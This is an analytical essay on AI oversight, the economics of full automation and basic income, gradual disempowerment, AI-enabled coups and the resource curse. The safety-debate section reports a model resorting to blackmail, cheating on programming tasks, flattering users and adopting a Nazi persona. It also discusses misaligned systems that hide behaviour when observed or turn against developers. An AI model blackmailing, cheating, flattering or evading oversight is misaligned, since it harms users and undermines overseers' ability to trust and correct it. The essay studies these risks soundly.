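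AI already acts too often for people to check everything. At one minute per decision, a person working 160 hours a month could check 9,600 decisions, so Anthropic would have needed over 100,000 reviewers to replace its automatic monitor in August 2026. Two or three people could have checked the decisions that the monitor blocked, but the monitor would then have determined what they saw.

Human control causes much less delay if people keep a few large decisions instead of many small ones. A parliament passes one budget a year whether the economy is large or small, and a constitutional court does not need to hear ten times as many cases when factories produce ten times as much. Some delays are also deliberate. A court gives the other side time to answer, and a legislature debates a bill more than once, because a quick decision might be a bad one.

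War allows less time for people to decide. Some naval guns can already fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order on each target, since the crew would have only seconds to give one. The commander can still decide beforehand whether to switch the system on, where and for how long. This keeps a person in charge of whether to fight, but not of each shot. If whole campaigns moved at that speed, the commander might be left with only the first decision, and would have to make it without knowing what would follow.

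### Supervisors who cannot follow the work

The usual reassurance is that there will be a "human in the loop". In *Beyond human in the loop*, Haldar notes that this generally means a person who approves, checks or corrects an agent's work, or steps in when something goes wrong. Each of these tasks requires the person to understand enough of the work to recognise a mistake.

Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh studied the problem in a computational biology laboratory. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), they explain that a user who gives an agent a goal also leaves it room to decide how to pursue it. The agent may drift from what the user meant, and because it acts quickly and across many systems, a small error can spread before anyone notices. According to Oregon State University's description of a talk about this research, also titled *The Oversight Fallacy*, supervisors have to understand what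 the agent is doing, see the parts that matter, be able to limit its actions, and intervene in time, as well as review results or approve next steps.

Asking the machine to explain itself may not help. Autor and Thompson point out that AI uses examples to learn much that nobody has written down as rules, and that it can almost never explain this knowledge to people in words. A bank's human auditor might ask why an AI system approved a loan and get an explanation that sounds sensible but omits the deciding factor. If she has no other way to judge the loan, her approval does little to check the system's decision.

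Competent supervisors could also become scarce. Senior programmers can check AI's code because they spent years writing their own, and AI now does much of the basic programming that beginners used to learn from. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships, formal courses and simulators to replace that practice if expertise remains valuable enough. A law could require such training even where the market no longer paid for it.

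People can sometimes supervise a machine without matching its skill. A chess arbiter who could never find a computer's best move can still see which side has been checkmated, and can stop the game if a player breaks the rules. Shareholders who know nothing about refrigerators can see whether their company has opened its factory. People can supervise machines much more skilled than they are when they can recognise the result for themselves and still undo the damage. Supervision is much weaker when the result takes decades to appear, as with a nuclear waste store, or when people know about it only from records that the same machines keep.

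Aviation shows both the value and the limits of a legal requirement. American and European rules require two pilots in the cockpit of an airliner, although the autopilot flies most of the journey. The pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and commercial flying has become very safe. But in 2009, when ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected and the crew did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled. All 228 people on board died. The crew were trained and had full legal authority, but they failed when they had to take over from an autopilot, which is a far simpler machine than an AI system that can do every job.

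European law already distinguishes between making a decision and signing it. With some exceptions, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A bank might try to satisfy this by having an employee sign every refusal of credit. In December 2023, ruling on a complaint involving the German credit-scoring agency SCHUFA, the European Union's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A court can therefore examine who really made a decision, even if an employee signed it. But this requires judges who are independent of the system and a customer who knows enough to complain.

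### Rivals who reserve different jobs

The two-pilot rule has probably lasted partly because competing airlines all have to pay for the second pilot. A government can likewise require human judges and auditors. If the law requires every large company to have a human auditor, no company gains an advantage over its domestic rivals by dismissing its own. Companies could still move to a country without the requirement, but a government can demand the audit from anyone who wants to sell in its market. Governments with large markets have more power to insist on this.

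No common lawmaker can require all armies to keep people in command. If one country's forces respond within seconds and another's wait ten minutes for a general's decision, the second country may lose battles because of the delay. Its leaders might put machines in command without wanting to, just because they believe the other side has done so or soon will. Secrecy makes that belief hard to disprove.

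Rival countries have agreed to leave at least one military decision to people. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was probably one of the easiest decisions to agree on, because a machine's false alarm could destroy both countries. The statement did not provide for inspections or cover conventional forces, whose defeat might lead a country to consider using nuclear weapons. A similar promise about conventional forces would be much harder to keep, because each side could gain from breaking it and neither could easily tell whether a person or a machine had given the other side's orders.

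## The case for full automation with shared wealth

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, expect the law to move away from reserving jobs for people. In *Life after work*, they suggest that it may come to regard human labour as superfluous or even inhumane. They think full automation will make wages collapse but will probably make most people vastly better off, and they want to bring it about as soon as possible.

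Their company sells automation, and the essay ends with a notice that it is hiring software engineers. In a forum discussion of their later essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Nick Laing said he found it hard to trust arguments from people whose business is to speed up AI until machines do most of the valuable work. Barnett replied that he held these views before he had any plan to found a company, and that hundreds of his comments and posts since 2023 show this. He conceded that he stands to profit far more from his views than Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, does from his. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out that MIRI depends on donors who fear AI. These interests are a good reason to check both sides' figures, but they don't show whether their arguments are sound.

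### Why wages would fall

Barnett (2025) explained why wages are expected to fall in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by the research institute Epoch AI. Suppose a bookkeeper earns 30 dollars an hour, and an AI system that does the work equally well costs 2 dollars an hour to run. If anyone can start another copy at that price, no employer has a reason to pay the bookkeeper more than 2 dollars an hour. At 2,000 hours a year, she would earn 4,000 dollars, too little to live on in a rich country. If the running cost fell to 20 cents an hour, she would earn 400 dollars a year.

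In an economy of human workers, wages can't stay below what people need to survive, because some workers would die and the shortage of labour would push pay up again. Copies of an AI system need only hardware and electricity, so they could keep working at a wage on which a person would starve. However, their running cost includes rent for the hardware, which could stay high as long as chips are scarce.

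Barnett uses a standard formula for the output of a whole economy:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

Y is output, L is labour, K is physical capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b are between 0 and 1. Competing employers pay a worker what one more worker would add to output, which in this formula is a × Y/L. For example, if a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, and AI multiplies the supply of labour by 100 while capital and technology stay the same, output rises about sixteenfold but wages fall by 84%. If capital also grows a hundredfold, output rises a hundredfold and wages stay where they were.

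Wages in the first years therefore depend largely on whether AI workers multiply faster than the things they work with. Barnett thinks they might, because the world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take long planning and many permits. But AI could also speed up construction and invention. In the example with fixed capital, technology would have to improve about 6.3-fold to keep wages level. Barnett finds it plausible that innovation will keep wages up for many years, even after companies widely adopt AI.

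Barnett is more pessimistic about the long run because investment cannot create more land. Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. A hundredfold increase in both labour and capital then raises output only 63-fold, and wages fall by 37%. Technology can offset this only while it keeps improving. Even 1% annual productivity growth would, over 30,000 years, multiply productivity by about 10^129, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, he expects a return to the conditions before the Industrial Revolution, when population growth on limited farmland kept most people poor.

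He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will crash below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These dates don't follow from the argument about physical limits, since he thinks we are still far from those limits. The nearer date depends on how fast the number of AI workers grows relative to physical capital, and on other things that might protect wages, such as regulation, customers who prefer people, and distrust of AI in management. He argues that comparative advantage may still leave people something useful to do, but doesn't guarantee that their pay will buy enough food.

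### Income without wages

When AI multiplies labour by 100, people supply only 1% of it. In the first example, their share of total output falls from 60% to 0.6%. The rest goes to whoever owns the AI systems and other capital. Barnett and colleagues therefore expect people to live on investments, rent and government payments. The bookkeeper might now receive $60,000 in wages and $2,000 in dividends. If her wages fell to $4,000, her dividends rose tenfold to $20,000 and the state paid her $50,000, her income would rise to $74,000.

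They claim that if machines took most people's jobs, output would also grow enormously. Replacing workers does not by itself cause much growth. If an AI bookkeeper that cost 29 dollars an hour replaced a person who cost 30, the economy would gain only one dollar an hour. The growth comes from adding more workers, and they argue that an AI workforce could quickly expand to trillions of digital workers and robots. That is reasonable if copies are cheap and have enough equipment and power to work with. If factories and power lines take longer to build, many people could lose their wages well before the new wealth arrives.

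Barnett and colleagues use child labour as a historical example. On traditional farms, children might start helping at five, because their families could not afford to let them play. Reapers, steel ploughs and factory machines made families richer, and parents stopped sending their children to work. Societies then built schools and largely outlawed child labour. Barnett and colleagues expect adults to leave work in much the same way. But children could stop working because their parents earned more and had reasons to share the money with them. After full automation, nearly everyone would depend on whoever owned or taxed the machines, as those children depended on their parents.

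Qatar is their present-day example. By their figures, migrants make up about 94% of the workforce, and only Qatari citizens, the other 6%, can claim most welfare benefits. Citizens can retire early at 50, and the minimum pension is over $5,700 a month. They argue that all of humanity could live like those citizens, with thousands of robots for each person.

Qatar does show that people can prosper on income they do not earn by working. It is weaker evidence that a large workforce makes its hosts rich, because much of the country's wealth comes from natural gas. Qatari citizens also own that gas through their state, whereas most people own very little of the AI industry. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people without capital might lead dreary lives or even starve, though they consider the risk quite small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies". They expect rich countries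 to keep spending a growing share of their output on pensions, health care and other support, as those countries have for a century.

### What 150,000 dollars for every adult would cost

Barnett and colleagues call a tenfold rise in output a very conservative estimate. If American tax revenue rose in proportion, they write, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year.

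According to official statistics, the United States produced about $29.2 trillion in goods and services in 2024. The federal government collected about $4.9 trillion, and the country had about 267 million adults. Ten times that revenue would be $49 trillion. Paying each adult $150,000 would take about $40 trillion and leave $9 trillion, nearly twice what the government collects today. So the arithmetic is right if output and revenue both rise tenfold.

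The payment would take about 13.7% of the larger output. The same share of today's output would give each adult 15,000 dollars a year, which would still take more than 80% of present federal revenue. The comfortable income therefore depends on the economy growing enough before wages collapse. An economy that grows by 3% a year needs about 78 years to become ten times larger. At 10% it needs 24 years, and at 30% about nine. If output had only doubled by the time wages collapsed, the same share would pay each adult 30,000 dollars a year.

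Without new tax laws, revenue would not rise in proportion to output. Payroll taxes bring in about a third of federal revenue, and much of the income tax also falls on wages. If the government lost most of this, it would have to tax capital, and it now taxes company profits lightly. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), the computer scientist Aran Nayebi uses an effective federal rate of 14.5%. At that rate, an economy ten times today's size would yield just under 160,000 dollars per adult if all output were company profit. That would cover the payment but leave little for courts, hospitals or defence. The real yield would be lower because companies have to replace worn-out machines before they make a profit.

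*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) recommends considering a payment that rises with total output or capital, because a fixed one would quickly become irrelevant in a growing economy. It also notes that an equal payment does not by itself narrow income gaps. If one person has 10,000 dollars, another has a million and both receive 50,000, the difference between them is still 990,000. How much inequality falls depends on who pays the taxes.

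### Nayebi's test of AI profits

Nayebi asks how productive AI would have to become before income from AI alone could fund a payment of 12,000 dollars per adult, or 11% of American output. The 2025 model assumes that machines can do 42% of tasks and that no new kinds of work appear. It is a test of what governments could afford, and Nayebi doesn't use it to predict a date. The budget balances when

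B/Y = Θ × (1 − c) × R

B/Y is the payment as a share of output. Θ is the share of AI income that the public captures through taxes or ownership, and c is the share spent on running the systems and complying with rules. R is the income from AI capital as a share of output. It rises as AI becomes more productive at the tasks machines can do.

Nayebi finds that AI would need to be about 5.6 times as productive as today's automation if public capture were 14.5% and costs were 60%. If the public captured a third, 3.2 times would be enough. The table uses national tax rates as rough stand-ins for public capture, as Nayebi does, and adds the value of R that the budget equation requires.

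| Public capture of AI income | Productivity needed, compared with today's automation | AI income needed, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (United Arab Emirates, taxes only) | 7.7 times | 306% |
| 14.5% (United States) | 5.6 times | 190% |
| 22% (Norway) | 4.2 times | 125% |
| 29.7% (Japan, large companies) | 3.5 times | 93% |
| 33% | 3.2 times | 83% |

Income from AI cannot exceed everything the economy produces, so the first three rows are impossible. With running costs at 60%, the public would have to capture at least 27.5% of AI income to fund the payment, even if AI earned all the income in the economy. Below that share, better AI could not make up the difference. The 5.6 figure is therefore unreliable, but Nayebi's main conclusion, that capability alone is not decisive, becomes stronger. Cheaper AI would help. Taxes on other income, including what chip makers and power companies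 earn from AI's running costs, would also help, but AI profits would then no longer fund the whole payment.

Under full automation, almost all income would come from capital, and the size of the payment would depend mainly on how much of that income the public captured. Mechanize's payment of 150,000 dollars equals 13.7% of output. If costs stayed at 60% of output, the public would have to capture about 34% of capital income after costs to fund it, which would leave nothing for other public spending. Japan's tax rate is fairly close to this, so such a share is not far-fetched. But Nayebi warns that a high official rate may raise little if companies move their profits abroad or stop investing.

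In the model, competition can also make a payment harder to fund. When a few companies dominate AI, they earn larger profits that a government could tax, whereas competition passes more of the gains to customers through lower prices. Nayebi does not recommend monopoly, since dominant suppliers can exclude rivals and make governments dependent on them. But a government that breaks up an AI monopoly may need another source of revenue.

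### Cash or shares in the machines

Trammell and Ho compare ways of distributing income by how much control each gives citizens over the capital that produces it. A basic income gives the least, since citizens can influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund also lets the state vote as a shareholder, and universal basic capital lets citizens vote as shareholders themselves.

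The difference would matter if a large AI company moved from California to Singapore. The United States might lose much of the tax revenue that funds a basic income, but a fund or a citizen that owned shares in the company would still receive dividends. But people could sell their shares and spend the money. Trammell and Ho note that governments might restrict this, just as they might stop people from borrowing against future basic income payments.

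People could buy shares with their basic income, so it isn't obvious that the state should hand them out. Trammell and Ho offer three reasons why perhaps it should. People used to living on wages may save too little. Widespread ownership may protect everyone, including people who would not have bought shares themselves, from the political power of a few very rich owners. And a large fund may be able to invest more cheaply than millions of small savers, or buy into private companies that they can't.

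The option at the far end of Trammell and Ho's scale, which they admit sounds cartoonish, is for each citizen to own some valuable equipment fitted with a switch to shut it down. People could then withdraw their machines from production, much as workers withdraw their labour in a strike. Trammell and Ho acknowledge immense risks in doing this badly, and use the example mainly to show that people could have much more control than a basic income gives them.

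The economic case depends on the case for safety, because a shareholder's rights have value only while the systems that run the company, the bank and the courts uphold them. Barnett wrote in January 2025 that people might eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and that welfare and charity looked especially promising if alignment ensured continued support for human well-being.

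### Countries that own no AI

Mechanize's reassurance applies to high-income democracies, where most people do not live. Nayebi observes that a country with AI companies or data centres can often tax AI profits more easily than one that mainly imports AI services. An importing country may have to tax payments as they leave, require companies to report what they earn there, and cooperate with other governments on audits.

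Suppose a country with 50 million adults pays foreign AI companies 10 billion dollars a year. A 10% withholding tax, which customers deduct before they pay, would raise a billion dollars, or 20 dollars per adult. The payments would be much larger under full automation, but the country's people would no longer have wages to pay with. The country could still sell any minerals, farmland or energy it had. Robots would also replace the migrants who work in places like Qatar, and the money those workers send home would stop.

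*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari for the view that a world able to automate all labour would need a globally administered basic income. No world government exists to collect the taxes for it. Countries could instead buy shares in foreign AI companies while they still have other income. Norway similarly invests its oil revenue for the long term through a public fund. Poor countries need such a fund most but have the least money to start one.

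### Training, evolution and human-like failures

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes its case for safety in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods would give a superintelligence alien preferences, and that it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They rely on the same comparison with evolution that Soares used in an earlier post on long tasks.

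Barnett and colleagues consider evolution a poor comparison for AI training. Evolution can change an animal's behaviour only through its genes, which contain very little information compared with its brain and nothing of what it learns during its life. Training directly adjusts every connection in an AI model. They instead compare training to how a human brain learns. People tend to absorb what they are taught. For example, someone who grows up in a culture that universally condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

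A commenter who signs as S.K. answered the essay point by point on the forum LessWrong. S.K. countered its example of lending with extramarital sex, which people practise even where their culture condemns it. A more serious objection is that developers may reward the wrong behaviour. According to S.K., OpenAI's model GPT-4o learned to flatter its users because its training favoured flattery, although the company's own rules for its models forbade it. Fine control over a model makes this kind of mistake easier to correct once somebody notices it, but it doesn't ensure that developers reward the right thing.

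Yudkowsky and Soares also list real failures they attribute to alien drives. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, an earlier Claude model cheated on programming tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are bad but distinctly human, since people also blackmail, cheat and hate. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that AI systems with morals like ours should be as acceptable as the very intelligent humans Yudkowsky and Soares would like to see.

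S.K. disputes that all the failures look human. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals, and Grok took on its Nazi role after being told not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. S.K. thinks almost no ordinary person would react to that instruction in the same way. S.K. also argues that human drives would be little comfort, given what the Nazis did. In the forum discussion, Tristan Katz similarly wrote that a superintelligent human would be dangerous because they would want things other people don't. Bouchard objected that this abandons the book's argument for a different one. That objection fairly defends Mechanize's reply to the book, but it doesn't help the basic income scenario, which fails if AI harms people for familiar human reasons.

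Barnett and colleagues object more broadly that the theory cannot be tested. Millions of people use AI every day, and almost nobody catches it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model trained to seem friendly would seem friendly whatever its goals were. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, and that nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

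The cookie example works because we have long experience of colleagues, including what they do when they could easily get away with harm. Nobody has such experience of AI systems that could take over the world. S.K. points out that no existing model could survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying to destroy humanity. Millions of friendly conversations are good evidence that an AI system won't attack whenever it can talk to someone, but much weaker evidence that it wouldn't attack if it expected to win.

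### The limits of trial and error

Engineers made cars, aircraft and electricity safer by using them, seeing what went wrong and improving the next version. Barnett and colleagues expect the same of AI, and cite how much better OpenAI's models became at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The company achieved this by releasing models, observing failures and fixing them, rather than through any single discovery.

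Yudkowsky and Soares think this process must end once an AI system is strong enough to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. From then on, the system must never try to do either, because it would succeed. Developers can test their ideas only on weaker systems, but the ideas have to work the first time on one this strong.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that any such sharp line exists. They observe that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, but could not easily conquer the world. They argue that AI systems would likewise pass through a long middle period in which they could resist control in some situations but not others, and people could find and correct problems. Similarly, if parents used genetic engineering to have slightly more intelligent children in each generation, their descendants might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but society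 would have had many chances to notice trouble.

Gradual progress gives developers more attempts, but it doesn't make the final failure reversible. Engineers can learn from an air crash and change the next aircraft, but nobody would be in a position to change the next AI system after a permanent loss of control. Katz adds that people may not see the point of no return in advance. Early human species were more intelligent than other animals for a long time without dominating them, until *Homo sapiens* spread across the world.

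The middle period is useful only if people notice dangerous systems during it. S.K. uses *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, to illustrate how they might not. In it, a company improves its AI through a series of versions. One version becomes misaligned, but its developers don't notice because they can't read its reasoning. They get a warning only when its far more capable successor turns against them. Because the scenario is invented, it is evidence that gradual progress can end in a late surprise, but not that this is likely.

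Whether Mechanize's method works depends largely on how patient misaligned systems are. A system that tries to seize power too early will probably fail, and its developers will learn from the failure. If companies build many different systems, some may act too early, which would give the method a good chance of working. Its chance is much poorer if the systems are very similar and can all detect when they are being observed, or if companies respond to an early failure by training the next model to hide such behavior better.

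Barnett and colleagues end by contrasting the specific problems of existing AI with the claim that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Their criticisms weaken the case for near certainty, but Carlsmith's estimate of about 10% could still hold because it does not require alien preferences or a sudden leap in ability. S.K. argues that a superintelligence with an 80% chance of creating a utopia and a 20% chance of committing genocide would still be a bad thing to build.

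## Whether payments would last once human work is not needed

Suppose that full automation arrives, that every AI system obeys its owner and the law, and that the government pays everyone a comfortable income. People would then depend on the government's willingness to keep paying. Governments today have practical reasons to look after their citizens, and full automation would remove most of those reasons.

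Rulers have needed ordinary people to work, pay taxes, and serve in the army and police. People can withhold all of these, which gives them leverage even when nobody makes a threat. If a state collects 35% of what people earn, a woman who earns $50,000 a year for forty years will pay it $700,000, so spending $150,000 on her education is a good investment even for a minister who cares nothing about her. If machines do all the work, her education brings in no revenue, so the minister would have to want it for her sake.

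Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, give three reasons why states have come to treat ordinary people better: moral change since the Enlightenment, greater wealth and better technology, and the advantage that free, prosperous and educated citizens give a state over its rivals. They argue that AI would increase wealth and affect morals in complicated ways, but would remove the advantage over rivals.

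How much that matters depends on how much the moral change achieved without leverage, and the two have rarely occurred separately. In 1833 the British Parliament voted to free the slaves in most of its colonies and paid their owners 20 million pounds, about 40% of a year's government spending. The slaves had no votes, and the campaign against slavery was largely moral, but they had some leverage because slaves in Jamaica had just staged a large revolt.

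### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) traces what could follow in the economy, culture and the state. The paper applies the word "alignment" to societies as well as machines. An economy or a government is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep it aligned partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly just by being indispensable. They easily overlook how much they owe to being indispensable, because they always have been.

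Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and about 60% of the country's output goes to workers. Companies sell coffee that people like because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. A basic income could replace their wages, but companies would also increasingly let AI systems decide what to build and buy. Kulveit and colleagues call one possible result "relative disempowerment", in which people would be richer than they are now but a growing share of the economy would serve purposes that no person had chosen.

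In the worse case, which they call "absolute disempowerment", people could not meet even their basic needs. AI companies might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, so a government could pay the promised sum every month and still leave people poor. Suppose someone spends half her basic income on housing, food and electricity. If these triple in price and everything else becomes free, her payment has to rise by half to cover them.

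Ideas have always needed human followers, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. The argument about culture is that AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such an ideology going without human followers. This matters for the payments because people who want to defend them must first agree on what to demand. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's chatbot adopted in early 2023. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, as Kulveit and colleagues concede, and people did much of the spreading, so the example does not show that a culture can survive without people.

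Governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies after two generations. Governments have also relied on officials, judges and police officers to apply the law using their own judgement. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the rules, someone whose payment stopped might need another AI system to find out why.

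Using one institution to fix problems in another may not help. A basic income replaces people's lost wages, but it makes all of them dependent on the state just when the state no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues write that the state would have "gained economic leverage over humans". It could, for example, suspend payments to people who join banned demonstrations. Today, a protester who is fired can look for another employer.

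All of this can happen without a plot by AI systems or anyone else. Each company and ministry replaces people because the replacement works better, and those that refuse fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

*Gradual Disempowerment* is more convincing about the direction of these pressures than about how far they would go. Weaker incentives to serve people would not force a government to stop serving them, and elections would still give politicians a reason to continue. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which people lose power gradually, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Wars, shortages or a public revolt against automation could interrupt that progress, and might give people time to act while employers and armies still needed them.

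### When the money comes from machines

Drago and Laine compare AI to oil. Many rentier states, which live mainly on income from a natural resource, neglect their people because a better-educated population would add little to the government's income. Drago and Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse": once AI produces the revenue, there is no longer any incentive to invest in people. They expect this effect to be stronger than that of oil, because an oil state still needs people to run the wells, the army and the ministries, and it has to prepare for the day the oil runs out.

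Their argument is also a reply to the view that some jobs will survive because customers prefer people. Most parents would probably want a human teacher for their children. But if parents have no wages and the state gains nothing from schools, neither would pay the teacher's salary.

Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. In the average member state of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in 2022. Oil brings in about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine would take a rise in the company share towards those levels as a sign that the curse had begun. But Norway is one of the world's most secure democracies, so the source of revenue is not a sufficient warning by itself.

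They also fear competition between states, since a country that taxed its AI companies to support its people might fall behind one that didn't. Suppose growth is proportional to investment, and a country investing half its output grows by 20% a year. A rival that diverts 14% of output from investment to a basic income, about the share that Mechanize's proposal would take, grows by 14.4% a year. After ten years the first economy is about 60% larger than the second. This gap could matter a great deal between military rivals, although a country with strong allies or good defences could tolerate it.

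Laine counters this with a calculation of how cheap generosity might become. If American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, their wealth would have to double 16 times, or grow roughly 70,000-fold, for the gifts to reach 500,000 dollars for every person on Earth. This would take about 375 years at 3% annual growth, or about 42 years at 30%. In a very rich world, a little goodwill among a few owners might be enough to end poverty. Gifts of money would help less if land or energy became scarce, because they would not create more of either.

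Laine worries that even if everyone were fed, people's places in society would become fixed. Talent is hard to buy today. Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin started two years before Elon Musk's SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX left it far behind. If anyone with enough computers could run copies of the best engineer, a poor newcomer would have no such chance against a rich incumbent. Those who owned the most when AI took over the work would keep their lead, and people living on a basic income could not earn a place among them.

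### Soldiers who never refuse

Unlike slow neglect, a seizure of power would not leave elections and courts formally in place, and AI could make one easier by doing exactly what its commander ordered. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI systems loyal to them to take over a country, including one with a long democratic tradition.

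Someone who wants to seize a state by force has always needed many other people to go along. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. The general in charge of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to have the legislators dragged out, and that he had not carried out the order. The legislators voted to end martial law, and it lasted only about six hours. A government also has to avoid doing too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers come from, as Kulveit and colleagues observe, but machines used in place of soldiers would have no families there.

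Assuming that every system obeys does not settle whom it obeys. If police robots follow the president, they will not resist an unlawful order. If they follow the law, they can refuse, but somebody has to decide in advance how they will recognise an unlawful order in a confused situation where each side accuses the other of treason. They could also refuse a lawful order by mistake. Another way to keep a check on the president is to reserve some posts by law for human officers, who can refuse unlawful orders.

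A successful coup would not necessarily end the payments. A dictator might continue them to keep people quiet, and in a rich economy this would cost him little. But people would have no right to the income, since nobody could make him pay.

### Ten assumptions at 60% each

Economists who expect people to do well after full automation usually support their forecasts with models. In 2026, Kulveit criticized many of these models for assuming things that AI would put in doubt. His examples include some work by Philip Trammell. Trammell and Ho's comparison of cash payments and shares assumes that citizens can keep what they own.

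A citizen owns shares because a company or government office keeps an entry in a database, and because the state will use force to uphold it. Whoever controls the state and its machines can change the entry. Economic models generally leave out this risk because they treat property as secure.

Models also tend to treat people's wants as stable and their own. Parents can change what a five-year-old wants by persuading her, showing her something new or explaining what will happen. Kulveit suspects that AI systems far more capable than adults could do the same to them. The law protects children from some kinds of influence, and he suggests that adults may come to need protection too.

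Finally, models assume that AI owns nothing. If AI systems could own capital and spend money on their own goals, part of the economy's output would go to them. Total output could then rise while the part available to people fell.

Kulveit illustrates the effect of such assumptions with a forecast that depends on ten of them. If each has a 60% chance of being right, and a mistake in any one would reverse the result, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. He concludes that such a forecast has almost no practical value, even if its mathematics is perfect.

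The calculation treats the assumptions as independent, which is unfair to the economists. Secure property, honest courts and laws against manipulation tend to occur together because the same institutions maintain them. Suppose there is a 60% chance that those institutions stay strong. If they do, each assumption has a 90% chance of being right, and if they fail, each has a 15% chance. Each assumption is still 60% likely overall, but the chance that all ten hold is about 21%, or 35 times Kulveit's 0.6%. If the ten were always either all right or all wrong, it would be 60%. Kulveit notes that some assumptions conflict with each other, in which case the chance could be lower than 0.6%.

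The 0.6% is also not the chance that people would prosper, because a wrong assumption may turn out to help them and a government may keep paying for reasons that no model includes. The same arithmetic applies to pessimistic forecasts. *Gradual Disempowerment* rests on six main claims, and if these were independent and each 60% likely, all six would hold in fewer than 5% of cases. Any detailed forecast that depends on many uncertain claims deserves distrust. Kulveit's more useful advice is that anyone modelling the future should state openly who governs, what AI may own and who enforces property rights.

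### What happened in countries that live on oil

Resource income has already freed some governments from the need to tax their citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He related each country's democracy score, from 0 to 10 (most democratic), to its fuel exports as a share of output five years earlier. He controlled for average income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the country's own earlier score.

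A rise of one standard deviation in oil exports, a typical difference between countries, was associated with a fall of about half a point in the score. Countries as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points. The effect was larger in poor countries. Ross's model predicts that a new oilfield producing 10 billion dollars a year would lower the score by 0.93 in a country of 20 million people with an average income of 800 dollars, but by only 0.16 if the average income were 8,000 dollars. He saw no discernible harm from large discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States.

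Ross considered three ways oil could have this effect. Governments can use oil income to tax lightly and hand out favours, so that people make fewer demands. They can spend it on police and soldiers. Or their countries can become rich without the social changes, such as wider education, that usually help democracy. Income from AI could work in all three ways too.

Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with itself over time. This weakens his finding because it means most of his evidence came from differences between countries, and oil states may differ from others in ways he did not measure. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used records going back to 1800 and also allowed for lasting differences between countries. They concluded in 2011 that there was no resource curse.

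Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reexamined the same records. They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the time before the 1970s, but find a pronounced curse since about 1980. They attribute the difference to the events of the 1970s, which allowed governments in developing countries to capture the income from oil. Lall reached the same conclusion after filling gaps in the records with a method that tries several plausible values for each missing figure.

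O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, find no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy and freedom. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that two oil producers, Indonesia and Mexico, became democratic at the end of the last century. By 2013, in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross was calling a narrower claim robust, namely that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

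On that narrower claim, AI income would probably help existing dictators stay in power, but there is much less reason to expect established democracies to collapse. If Andersen and Ross are right about the 1970s, it may also matter whether the money passes through the government. If it does, shares that citizens hold directly would be safer than a fund that politicians control.

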